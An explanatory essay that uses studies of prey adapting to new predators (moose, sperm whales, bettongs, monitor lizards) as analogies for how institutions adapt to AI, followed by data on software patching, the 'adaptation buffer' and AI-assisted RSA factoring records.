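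Scandinavian moose adjust to danger, but mostly to danger from people. Ausilio, Wikenros and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting risk patterns from human hunters and a large carnivore*, tracked 17 female moose with GPS collars near the border between Sweden and Norway. During the hunting season, the moose avoided by day the places where hunters posed the most risk, and used them more at night, when hunters had gone home. They did not consistently avoid the places where wolves kill the most moose. The study's models predicted where moose would go only slightly better than chance, so other things clearly matter too, probably including food. According to *Behavioral effects of wolf presence on moose habitat selection*, wolves are 10 to 20 times as likely to kill a moose in clear-cuts and young forest as elsewhere, but young forest also has the most winter food.

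The Scandinavian results are consistent with those from Wyoming. The Wyoming mothers that became wary had each lost a calf, but a typical Scandinavian moose seldom meets a wolf, and wolves kill fewer than 10% of the moose each year. About three quarters of chased moose escape and could learn from the chase, but learning about wolves helps little when a moose is much more likely to be shot. The studies also measured different things, and a moose that pays more attention to howls is not necessarily harder to kill. The California foxes, similarly, changed their habits and kept dying. Institutions can be in a similar position to the Scandinavian moose. A court that hurries to clear its backlog, for example, has less time to notice faked evidence.

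People adjusted to the wolves much faster than the moose did. Wikenros found that hunters shot 44% fewer moose in the five years after wolves settled in an area than in the five years before, compared with a 20% fall in similar areas without wolves. Hunters and wildlife managers began cutting back in the first season. They could act before the herd shrank because county authorities set hunting quotas and hunters had to report every moose they shot.

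### Sperm whales and open boats

Nineteenth-century American whalers searched for sperm whales from sailing ships, often for days at a time. When they saw some, they lowered small boats, rowed up to the whales and threw harpoons by hand. They recorded in logbooks where they were each day, whether they saw sperm whales and how many they harpooned.

Whitehead, Smith and Rendell (2021), in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, used these logbooks to find out whether the whales became harder to catch. Their data covered 77,749 days of searching in the North Pacific, and whalers sighted sperm whales on 2,405 of them. For each sighting, the researchers worked out how long it had been since whalers first saw sperm whales within 1,000 kilometres. They also calculated the strike rate, the number of whales harpooned divided by the number of days with a sighting.

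The strike rate fell by about 58% in the first few years of whaling in a region, then levelled off. Most of the fall happened over roughly 2.4 years, less than a fifth of a sperm whale generation.

A difference in skill probably does not explain why the first whalers in the North Pacific did better than later arrivals, so the whales' behavior may have changed. In other oceans, where whaling had a longer history, the two groups did about equally well. The early arrivals processed 0.80 whales per day with a sighting, compared with 0.77 for the later group.

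Filtering could also explain the fall, if whalers caught the easiest whales first and left the rest. To come close to fitting the data, about 2% of whales would have to be so vulnerable that whalers harpooned them the first time they saw them, while the rest had a 1.6% chance of being hit per sighting. Even with this extreme split, the predicted fall was more gradual than the observed one.

Whales might instead have learned only from their own encounters. The problem is that encounters were rare. The share of whales that had met whalers after T years is

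Z(T) = 1 − e^(−365sT)

where s is the chance that whalers sight a given group on a given day. Whitehead and colleagues estimated s at 0.000313, or about one sighting every nine years. By that formula, only 24% of whales would have met whalers after 2.4 years, and 44% after five.

With social learning, each encounter can benefit more whales. Female sperm whales live with their young in family units of about ten. Two units typically travel together as a group for a week or two, then separate and join others. If a group behaves like experienced whales whenever either unit has met whalers before, the exponent in the formula roughly doubles, because each group has two chances of including an experienced unit. After 2.4 years, 43% of groups would have included at least one experienced unit, and after five years 69% would have.

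This version fitted the logbooks best. Its relative likelihood, calculated from the published scores, is about ten times that of learning within family units and about thirty times that of filtering. In this version, a whale's chance of being harpooned on a day when whalers saw its group was 4.4% if the group was naive and 1.9% if it was experienced.

The case for social learning is good but indirect, because it rests on the whalers' results and not on observations of whales teaching or copying each other. Whitehead and colleagues accept that several rival explanations together might also produce a steep fall in the whalers' success. Their model also cannot distinguish a naive family that learned something lasting from one that merely followed an experienced family to safety.

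Sperm whales defend themselves against killer whales, their most serious natural predator, by gathering at the surface in slow-moving groups and fighting back with their jaws and tails. This often works, but it gave men in rowing boats a cluster of slow targets. Like the kakapo that freezes in front of a cat, the whales recognised the danger and responded in the wrong way. Simply giving up the old defence would have helped, and deep dives would have worked too. Whalers also wrote that the whales warned each other, fled upwind and sometimes attacked the boats.

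These changes made sperm whales harder to harpoon, but whalers kept killing them. Open-boat whaling for sperm whales began in 1712 and peaked around 1840, and the population fell during that period. Right whales fared far worse against open boats. *Historical reconstruction of the population dynamics of southern right whales* estimates that right whales in the south-western Atlantic fell from about 58,000 to fewer than 2,000 by the 1830s. Around New Zealand, a population of more than 28,000 right whales shrank until fewer than 40 mature females remained, according to *An integrated approach to historical population assessment of the great whales*. Right whales are slow and return to sheltered bays to give birth, so whalers knew where to wait for them, and better evasion was less useful.

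### Steam ships and explosive harpoons

In the late nineteenth century, whalers began using steam-powered ships and guns that fired exploding harpoons. Steam power removed much of the advantage of fleeing upwind, and the guns could hit a whale from further away than a man could throw a harpoon. Attacking a large steamship was also much less likely to succeed than attacking a rowing boat. Diving still gave a whale time, but it had to come up to breathe. Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014), in *Emptying the oceans*, conclude that the new industry could catch "virtually any whale in any ocean". They estimate that it killed nearly 2.9 million large whales of all species in the twentieth century.

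Industrial whalers began hunting sperm whales in the early twentieth century, and hunted them most intensely between 1950 and 1970. By the middle of 1962, they had killed as many sperm whales as whalers took in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined, according to Boston magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*. Better weapons and better processing of the catch both contributed to the increase.

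Whitehead and Shin (2022), in *Current global population size, post-whaling trend and historical trajectory of sperm whales*, estimate that there were about 1.95 million sperm whales before commercial whaling and 845,000 in 2022. The pre-whaling population could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6 million, and the 2022 population anywhere from about 480,000 to 1.15 million.

Whaling may also have damaged the social groups in which whales learn. In the eastern tropical Pacific, sperm whale numbers seem to have kept falling by about 5% a year for perhaps 15 years after whaling stopped. Whitehead and Shin suspect this happened because whalers had killed too many breeding males and broken up the females' groups, though they call the evidence weak. They compare these effects with the lasting effects of poaching on elephants. If experienced whales teach naive ones, killing the experienced whales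 also removes knowledge that the survivors would have used.

The sperm whales' main relief came from the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Since then, whalers have killed an average of about 12 sperm whales a year.

### What fast learning depends on

An animal can learn from an attack only if the attack frightens it without killing it. Open-boat whaling was like this for most whales. Even in a naive group, a whale had a better than 95% chance of escaping the harpoon on the day whalers found it, and the chase could last for hours. Moose calves often died in attacks, but their mothers survived to have more.

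The animal also needs a cue it can connect with the harm. A howl comes before an attack and means much the same thing each time, and a rowing boat is similarly easy to recognise.

How quickly the lesson spreads then depends on contact between experienced and inexperienced animals. Sperm whales were unusually well placed to spread it because families kept changing companions. But experience seems to have remained fairly local, since whalers met naive whales again when they began hunting in a new region. Tradition can also hinder adaptation. *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation* gives the example of a population of killer whales that learn from each other to eat Chinook salmon. As the salmon have become scarce, the killer whales have declined, although they could eat other prey.

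Institutions can fail to spread lessons too. A company that hides a security breach may learn from it, but nobody else will.

The Scandinavian moose suggest one more requirement, which is that the new defence must be worth having.

### Why didn't the megafauna save themselves?

If moose can learn to fear wolves after one loss, and whales can learn to evade boats in a few years, why did so many large American mammals fail to cope with people? The prey in Surovell's simulation had five centuries to learn, and some South American animals had more than 2,000 years.

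Fast learning also weakens the idea that African mammals survived because they had evolved with humans and so were not naive. Nagaoka and colleagues note that Martin made this argument in 1967 and that some ecologists have since cited him for it.

There may be no puzzle in Australia, because the evidence that people hunted the extinct animals is so weak. The evidence for hunting is much stronger in the Americas, and the puzzle there has several possible answers.

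The extinct animals may have learned, but too little to survive. Surovell's simulated herd needed each person's catch to fall by more than half, so an improvement as large as the sperm whales' 58% would just save it if it came early enough. The same improvement would not save a species that breeds half as fast, which needs a fall of more than three quarters. This explanation fits the heavy losses among the largest species. It also fits the sperm whales, whose numbers fell in the open-boat period even though they had become harder to harpoon. It doesn't require the extinct animals to have been unusually stupid or fearless.

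Unfamiliarity with people probably made the first encounters worse for American mammals, but it's a poor explanation for their failing to learn over centuries. They had never met anything like a human hunter, while moose were relearning about an old enemy. But sperm whales had never met men in boats either, and they seem to have learned within a few years.

Early hunters may also have usually killed every animal they approached, leaving too few survivors to warn others. Solitary species would have had especially little chance to spread the knowledge that humans were dangerous. There is no good way to check this explanation, but it seems less likely for mammoths, which also died out and probably lived in families as elephants do.

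Alternatively, hunters may have kept moving on to animals that had not yet learned to be wary. Whalers did this when they opened new grounds, and the first Americans may have done it as they spread south. That could explain why hunting remained worthwhile, but not why the animals left behind also died out. Either people must have stayed and kept hunting the wary survivors, or something else must have killed them.

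Hunters could also learn, and they could change their methods faster than their prey could evolve. South America's Fishtail points may be an example. Aarhus University reports that archaeologists have found traps designed for very large animals. An animal that has learned to run from people gets no warning from a hidden trap, and people can use its tendency to run to drive it towards one.

Slow breeding combined with a growing number of hunters is the best supported of these answers because it needs only ordinary assumptions about the animals. Changes in hunting methods probably made things worse in some places.

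## Australian wildlife deliberately exposed to new dangers

Conservationists in Australia have tried to control how much danger native animals face at first, which nobody did when human hunters reached the Americas. They have exposed the animals to a few cats before many, or to small poisonous toads before large ones, hoping they will learn from the weaker threat and survive the stronger one. Iterative deployment rests on a similar hope about society and AI.

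### A few cats behind a fence

The burrowing bettong, a relative of the kangaroo, weighs about 1.5 kilograms and lives in shared burrows. It died out on the Australian mainland in the 20th century but survived on a few islands without cats or foxes. Many other Australian mammals have a similar history, and *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* treats this pattern as strong evidence that these introduced predators caused the losses. Reintroduced bettongs have lasted on the mainland only in reserves fenced to keep predators out.

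Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015) argue in *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* that such refuges make prey more naive, much as northern quolls on islands lost their fear of dingoes. Nobody expects to rid the whole mainland of cats, so animals that leave a refuge will have to live with some cats.

Earlier training programmes had used rubber bands, water pistols and stuffed predators on wheels. These often changed how animals behaved, but few studies showed that the animals then lived longer. At the Arid Recovery reserve in South Australia, researchers frightened bilbies (long-eared burrowing marsupials) with a fake cat and the smell of a real one. The trained bilbies later moved to new burrows when they smelled cats, according to Arid Recovery's *Prey Naivety*. The researchers then released bilbies outside the reserve. Only one trained and one untrained animal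 died in six months, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped.

Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic proposed using real predators instead, which would allow both learning and natural selection. The researchers would sterilise the predators, keep a separate protected population of prey, and remove the predators if the exposed population fell too far. The more prey the predators killed, the more the population should change, but the closer it would come to dying out.

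In October 2014, researchers at Arid Recovery moved 352 bettongs into a 26-square-kilometre paddock that contained one cat, and they added five sterilised cats in mid-2015. They moved another ten bettongs to a paddock without cats for comparison.

### Did the bettongs become warier?

In *Predator exposure improves anti-predator responses in a threatened mammal*, West, Letnic and colleagues (2017) measured flight initiation distance by walking towards radio-collared bettongs at night with a lamp. After six months, living with cats had made no difference to this distance. After a year, it had increased by about 18 metres in bettongs living with cats, relative to the comparison group, and the gap was about the same at 18 months. The exposed bettongs also approached food more slowly, but they didn't spend more time looking up while they ate.

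The paddock held only one cat when the researchers took the six-month measurements. One cat may have been too few for the bettongs to learn anything, and six months may also have been too short.

The test measured how bettongs reacted to people, so it can't show on its own that they had learned to recognise cats. Their reactions to smells suggest they had. Arid Recovery reports that bettongs exposed to cats approached the scents of cats and Tasmanian devils cautiously, while bettongs from the cat-free paddock reacted to neither. Tasmanian devils are native predators, but the bettongs' ancestors had lived on islands without them for about 8,000 years.

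West and colleagues compared each bettong with its own earlier behaviour and attributed the change to learning. The average change may be exaggerated, however, because the researchers could measure only seven exposed bettongs at 18 months, down from 16 at six months, and those seven could have been unusually quick learners.

### Did wariness keep the animals alive?

*Reversing the effects of evolutionary prey naiveté through controlled predator exposure* (Ross, Letnic and colleagues, 2019) describes the first survival test, which used bilbies that had lived with a few cats for two years and bilbies from a cat-free paddock. In a small pen, the exposed bilbies at first moved less and spent more time under cover, but this difference was gone after ten minutes. The researchers then put radio transmitters on 21 bilbies from each group and released them into a third paddock with more cats.

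In the first week, 43% of the unexposed bilbies died, compared with 14% of the exposed ones. After 40 days, 71% of the unexposed bilbies and 33% of the exposed ones had died, counting only animals whose fate was known. The researchers found cat DNA on all 14 carcasses they tested. This is good evidence that exposure helped for a few weeks, though the sample was small and 12 transmitters fell off before the end.

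Bettongs did not benefit in the same way. In *Individual traits influence survival of a reintroduced marsupial only at low predator densities*, Bannister, Letnic and colleagues (2021) describe releasing bettongs that had lived with cats for at least three years, alongside unexposed ones, into the same paddock as the bilbies. Cats soon killed most of the bettongs, so the team removed many of the cats and tried again a year later.

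| Release | Cats per square kilometre | Time followed | Exposed animals that survived | Unexposed animals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilbies, 2017 | More than in their home paddock | 40 days | 67% of known fates | 29% of known fates |
| Bettongs, 2017 | 0.41 | About 100 days | 3 of 19 | 1 of 20 |
| Bettongs, 2018 | 0.11 | About 250 days | 9 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

The number of cats affected the bettongs' survival far more than previous exposure to cats did. A bettong had about a 10% chance of surviving for 100 days at the higher cat density, compared with 96% at the lower density. The two releases took place in different years, so the number of cats may not explain the whole difference. With only about 20 animals in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from exposure.

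Even the lower cat density eventually proved too high. The study would have looked like a success if it had ended after 100 days, but after about 200 days many bettongs died within a month, although cat activity had not changed. Bannister and colleagues suggest that the cats may have run short of other food, or that some had learned to hunt bettongs or grown large enough to catch them.

Bilbies may have done better because they live mostly alone and often change burrows, while bettongs share permanent warrens that a cat can find and return to. Wild bilbies also survive in parts of mainland Australia, so their ancestors had experience of cats, whereas the bettongs' ancestors had spent about 7,000 years on islands without mammalian predators.

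All these releases took place inside the reserve's outer fence, so they don't show whether the gains would last in open country. The nearest evidence from outside a fence comes from woylies, another kind of bettong. *Dancing with the devil* describes woylies from a refuge that kept out foxes and cats but contained chuditch, which are native meat-eating marsupials. Conservationists released these woylies into bushland with all three predators, alongside woylies that had never lived in a refuge, and followed them for ten months. The study found no difference in survival that it could attribute to where the animals came from.

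That result fits the idea that living with chuditch kept the woylies alert. But the study didn't include woylies from a predator-free refuge, and these might have survived just as well.

### Which animals changed, and which merely survived?

Ross and colleagues could not tell whether the bilbies became more careful through learning or selection. Individual bilbies may have learned to be careful during two years with cats, or the cats may have eaten the careless ones.

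The evidence from bettongs is clearer. In *Addressing prey naivety in native mammals by accelerating selection for antipredator traits*, Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues (2023) followed a population exposed to cats for five years. The exposed bettongs came to flee at about twice the distance of the unexposed ones, and their hind feet became longer. Before cat numbers peaked, bettongs with longer feet were more likely to survive in the paddock with cats, but not in the one without. Longer feet may help a bettong escape, or bettongs with longer feet may be bigger and therefore harder for a cat to kill.

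Foot length isn't learned, so the researchers tested whether the difference was inherited. They put adults from both populations in one pen, where their young grew up in the same conditions, and measured 21 of the young at about the same age. Those with exposed mothers had hind feet 2.6 millimetres longer on average. This suggests a genetic change, but a mother's condition or experience can also affect how her young develop.

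In the 2018 release by Bannister and colleagues, bettongs with longer feet lived longer. Each extra millimetre was associated with an estimated 23% or so lower risk of death. But the exposed group as a whole survived no better than the unexposed group. Its feet were only a millimetre or two longer on average, and many unexposed bettongs had feet just as long. Selection was changing the population in a useful way, but after three years the change was still too small to improve the group's survival.

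### When the cats multiplied

The bettongs seemed to cope well at first, increasing from about 350 to more than 1,000 in the cat paddock by May 2017. But after October 2016, Arid Recovery added several more cats, which began to breed. Cat density reached 2.08 per square kilometre, or about 50 cats in the paddock. The bettong population collapsed between October 2017 and February 2018, and staff removed most of the cats in early 2018.

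The bettongs were becoming warier throughout this period, but the number of cats grew faster than the bettongs' defences. Moseby, Van der Weyde and colleagues found no sign that long-footed bettongs survived the collapse better than others. Too few may have survived to show a difference, or there may have been so many cats that a slightly longer foot no longer helped.

Without predators, the bettongs in the comparison paddock became so numerous that staff removed nearly 400 to protect the vegetation. When a severe drought came in late 2018, 82% of the radio-collared bettongs there died within five months, apparently of starvation. In the cat paddock, 15% died over the same period.

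In 2008, researchers at Arid Recovery moved an earlier group of 66 bettongs into the same paddock, where they lived with an unknown number of cats for three years. A single fox then got in and wiped out the bettongs within 12 months, according to *Understanding predator densities for successful co-existence of alien predators and threatened prey* (Moseby, Letnic and Blumstein, 2019). No one knows how well the bettongs had adapted to cats, but any adaptation did not save them from a different kind of predator.

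Staff in the cat experiment could remove the cats when the danger became too great. A company can similarly withdraw an AI system that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

### Teaching animals not to eat cane toads

People brought poisonous cane toads to Australia in 1935 to control pests of sugar cane, and the toads have since spread over more than 1.2 million square kilometres, according to *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*. Several native predators declined steeply as the toads reached them.

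A predator that eats a large toad may die before it can learn to avoid toads. Taste-aversion training gives it a first encounter it can survive. *Taking the bait* explains that researchers offer the predator some toad flesh, or a small live toad with too little poison to kill it. The predator becomes sick, connects the sickness with the taste and smell of toad, and refuses toads from then on.

O'Donnell, Webb and Shine reported an early field test in 2010. They trained young northern quolls by feeding them a small dead toad containing a drug that causes nausea, then released trained and untrained quolls in an area with toads. The trained quolls were less likely to attack toads and survived longer.

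Genetic tests later indicated that descendants of some trained quolls were surviving among toads after several generations. The tests can't show whether young quolls learned from their mothers, inherited some caution or happened to eat a small toad first. Training quolls to avoid toads also doesn't protect them from other dangers, such as the dingoes in Kakadu.

The most extensive training described here involved freshwater crocodiles. Toads had reduced some of their populations by more than 70%. For *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (2024), Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues put out 2,395 toad carcasses as bait in four gorge systems in north-western Australia, after removing the poison and adding a chemical that causes nausea. They also set out chicken for comparison and watched with automatic cameras.

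The crocodiles soon avoided the toad baits but continued to eat the chicken, so they had not simply become wary of baits. When live toads arrived, many crocodiles died at a site without training, but not at nearby sites with it. This is weaker evidence that the training worked, because the single untrained site may have differed in other ways.

*Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that wild crocodiles in toad-free areas ate toad and chicken baits equally often, while those in areas that toads had reached less than eight years earlier mostly refused toad. The crocodiles in the invaded areas might have learned to avoid toad, or the toads might have killed the ones that liked it. The training experiment also helps to separate these explanations. Its baits contained no toad poison, so poisoning could not have removed the crocodiles that ate them.

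### Small toads before large ones

Large adult toads tend to lead an invasion, so a predator often meets the deadliest toads first. In a separate project, also published in 2024, Ward-Fear, Shine and other researchers tried to reverse this order for monitor lizards in north-western Australia by releasing toad eggs, tadpoles and small toads before the main invasion arrived. A lizard that ate one of these small toads would probably get sick but recover. Yellow-spotted monitors persisted at the treated sites but nearly disappeared from untreated ones.

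The toads were going to arrive anyway, and the lizards' chances of survival depended on whether they met small toads first. A gradual increase in the number of toads would not have helped if the first ones were large enough to kill a lizard. Similarly, a gradual rise in AI capability would give a bank little practice if the first AI-assisted attack it noticed was big enough to ruin it.

Without such help, filtering could explain much of what looks like learning in monitor lizards. *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist with a toxic invader* reports that about 40% of monitors from toad-free areas refused a toad leg but readily ate other food. In areas with toads, almost none would eat toad, even where toads had been present for 80 years.

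If toads killed every lizard willing to eat one, the population would fall by 60% and all the survivors would refuse toad, although no lizard had learned anything. Real populations of one monitor species have fallen by more than 90%, so some lizards that would have refused a toad leg on the day of the test may have eaten a toad on another day. The study's results are also consistent with learning, but they don't show how many of today's cautious lizards had to learn.

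### How much exposure, to what and how often

Researchers can control the strength of the exposure more easily with toads than with cats. They can choose toads too small to kill a lizard, but a cat can kill any bettong it catches. Using fewer cats makes attacks rarer but no less dangerous, and the cats can breed.

The safe number of cats also depends on the bettongs' circumstances. Moseby, Letnic and Blumstein found that bettongs and bilbies in the exposure paddock increased while cat density rose from 0.038 to 0.46 per square kilometre. A new release of bettongs failed at a slightly lower density, 0.41. The first group had settled in before most of the cats arrived, which may have helped. But most deaths in the 2018 release came after more than 200 days, when those bettongs had also had time to settle.

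The weaker danger also has to resemble the stronger one in a way the animal can detect. A small toad tastes and smells much like a large one, so getting sick from a small toad can teach a predator to avoid toads of either size. Imitations work less reliably. Some yellow-spotted monitors that learned to avoid toad-flesh sausages later ate real toads.

Repeated exposure can strengthen an animal's avoidance of a new danger. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* reports that rainbowfish from waters without cane toads attacked toad tadpoles and native tadpoles equally at first, then attacked toad tadpoles less after repeated contact. Fish from waters with toads were cautious from the start, even after months in captivity. They may have remembered earlier encounters or inherited their caution.

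Repeated training also matters when the population keeps changing. Ward-Fear and colleagues found that baiting over several years continued to improve crocodile survival in gorges with good connections to other waterways. Crocodiles that had never eaten a bait could swim into these gorges and would need training.

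## Computer security as AI attackers improve

Conservationists gave monitor lizards a first encounter they could survive by releasing small toads ahead of the main invasion. An AI developer can similarly let the people who defend computers use a powerful model before attackers have anything like it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this in 2026. Computer security is also the best-measured case of institutional adaptation, because defenders record when they learn of a flaw, when they fix it, and when attackers first use it.

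### The race between attackers and patches

Some software flaws let an attacker break in. A well-meaning person who finds one tells the software's maker privately, and the maker writes a fix, called a patch. The flaw then becomes public, usually with an entry in an international catalogue, and every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch. By convention, finders wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or until about 45 days after the patch if one is ready sooner (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

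Attackers can start using a flaw at any point in this sequence. Suppose an organisation installs a patch 43 days after the flaw becomes public. It is safe if attackers first use the flaw on day 80, but exposed for 33 days if they start on day 10. If they had already been using the flaw for a week before publication, it is exposed for 50 days, and in the first week there may have been no patch to install.

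The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) give the timing of attacks. The main source on patching is Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes more than a billion patching records that the security company Qualys contributed to the study.

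| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 24% | 29% | 23% | VulnCheck, Garrity |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | – | 120 days | 80 days | Garrity |
| Median time to full patching | 32 days | 43 days | – | Help Net Security |
| Known-exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% | – | Help Net Security |
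| Cases still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% | – | Abbasi |

The years in the patching rows are approximate, since Verizon's latest study ends in October 2025.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws, on average, about seven days before a patch was released (Kutscher, 2026). This is compatible with VulnCheck's median of 120 days because Mandiant counts from the patch's release and uses a mean, which can fall below zero if attackers secretly used a few flaws for months beforehand. Mandiant also draws its data from the break-ins it investigates, which may not be typical.

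Attackers also used flaws more often. CyberScoop reports that exploited flaws accounted for 31% of the known ways attackers got into the organisations in Verizon's study, up from 20% a year earlier. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, about twice as many as the year before.

Patching got slower mainly because there was more to patch. Organisations still took a median of nine days to close a case after detecting it, and Abbasi reports that they closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year. But the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. Some organisations patched flaws before they appeared on the US government's list of known-exploited flaws. They fixed 30% more cases this way than in 2024, but the share of cases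 fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Verizon suggested that these records may reveal a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can move when people must check and approve each change. This limit would be similar to a population's critical rate of change, the fastest steady change that the population can follow without dying out. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But its figures do show that defenders can improve every year and still fall behind, as the bettongs at Arid Recovery did when the cats multiplied.

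### How much of this is due to AI?

The data on slower patching come from before the surge in AI-assisted bug-hunting, so AI did not cause the slowdown. Mandiant found attackers using AI to speed up parts of their work, but it does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful break-ins to ordinary human and organisational failures.

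AI's effect on the discovery of flaws became obvious in 2026. The number of flaws published in the first half of the year was 45% higher than in the previous six months. The number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%, and they used about 200 within a month of publication, similar to earlier periods. Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws.

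These numbers suggest that AI had not yet produced a wave of attacks by mid-2026. They are weaker evidence of how much attackers benefit from AI, since an attacker can use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found. Such use might partly explain the fall in the median from 120 days to 80, but nobody has shown that it does. Many attacks also come months or years after a flaw is published, so attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws published in 2026.

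AI can speed up patching too. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. But AI-written patches can add new flaws, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes, so someone still has to check them.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders have some warning when a dangerous capability first appears in a few expensive systems. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time before the capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. She argues that society should use this time to build defences, because trying to prevent the capability's spread indefinitely would be intrusive and futile.

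The reasoning depends on distinguishing the best AI at any moment from AI with a fixed level of ability. The best systems keep getting more expensive to build, so few organisations can afford them. But an attacker only needs a system good enough to breach the target. Once a model can help a novice attack a power grid, later models with the same ability will cost less and less, and eventually anyone can have one.

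*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper computing. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets someone with a given budget reach a higher level. The largest developers benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach new capabilities first. The access effect later brings the same capabilities to everyone else, and institutions can use the time in between to adapt.

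Falling costs shorten it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, something that costs C today will cost

C / 13ᵗ

after t years. A task that costs $10,000 would therefore cost $770 after a year and $59 after two. Other estimates vary widely, partly because they use different tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects several of them, and the last column below shows what each would imply.

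| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Time for $10,000 to become $100 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard mathematics test | 3.2-fold | 3.9 years |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| MATH 500, another mathematics test | 24.5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Top of an earlier Epoch AI range | 1,000-fold | 8 months |

None of these tests measures the ability to break into computers, so they give only a rough idea of how long a buffer against hacking would last. The buffer's length depends on access as well as price. If a developer keeps a model private, the buffer lasts until someone else releases an equivalent or steals the original.

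More direct estimates put the lag at about a year or less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best freely downloadable models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the leading models by a year at most. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as its restricted Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

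A year is long enough to deal with any single flaw. Even if a maker takes the full 90 days to write a patch and its customers take another 43 to install it, the process lasts about four and a half months. But defenders may have to fix tens of thousands of flaws at once, and some old equipment can't be updated.

Toner writes that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, or researchers could do so by forecasting it earlier, so that defenders start sooner. Neither is certain to work. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and then there would be no buffer. Toner doubts that defences could keep up if several new dangers arrived within a few years. Toner is also much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable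 than themselves.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Patching is only one way to use the time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which AI capabilities exist or how widely they spread. Restricting a model is therefore not adaptation under this definition, but it can give institutions more time to adapt.

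They sort protective measures by the point at which each one interrupts the harm. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access. To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company could train staff to spot the emails and limit how many people can open sensitive files. As a remedy, it could keep some false documents on its servers, so that buyers of the stolen files can't trust them.

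For attacks on power grids or hospitals, the corresponding measures include agreements between countries to prosecute attackers, AI that finds and patches flaws, and backup power with rehearsed plans for restarting the grid. Backup power and restart plans help even when a patch comes too late or nobody predicted the attack.

Attackers also target remedies. In 2025 Mandiant saw ransomware groups, which lock up an organisation's data and demand payment, increasingly attack backups as well, so that victims could not restore their systems without paying. Kutscher recommends separating backups from the main network and storing them in a form that no one can alter.

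Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures the effect. They warn that knowing what to do is often not enough, and note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Computer security goes through this cycle much faster than schools or legislatures do, but it has had long delays too.

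### A danger with twenty years' notice

RSA is a method of encryption and digital signature that relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into the two primes that multiply to make it. The more bits the number has, the harder it is to factor. Researchers test RSA's strength by trying to factor published challenge numbers, and from 2020 the public record stood at 829 bits.

PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reports that the record for factoring RSA numbers was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with Devin, the company's AI coding agent. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and both men used otherwise idle machines. So the mathematics was already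 known, and AI did engineering work that few people had the skill or time to do.

Many systems once used 1024-bit keys. Factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one, according to the standard formula for the best known factoring method. That is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a large company, and Weis said 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of graphics chips.

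Defenders had years of warning. In 2005 the US standards agency, NIST, advised federal agencies to rely on keys of this length only until 2010. It later allowed a transition period and disallowed these keys for new digital signatures after 2013. The records of September 2026 came nearly 13 years after that deadline.

Most public websites moved to longer keys in time. The companies that issue website certificates stopped issuing them for 1024-bit keys around the end of 2013, and browsers then stopped trusting the old ones, so a site that did nothing would have lost its visitors. Elsewhere the change was slower. The technical standard for signing email, updated in 2018, recommends 2048 bits but still permits 1024. Other short keys remain in old devices and private networks, where nobody can count them all, so there is no reliable total for September 2026.

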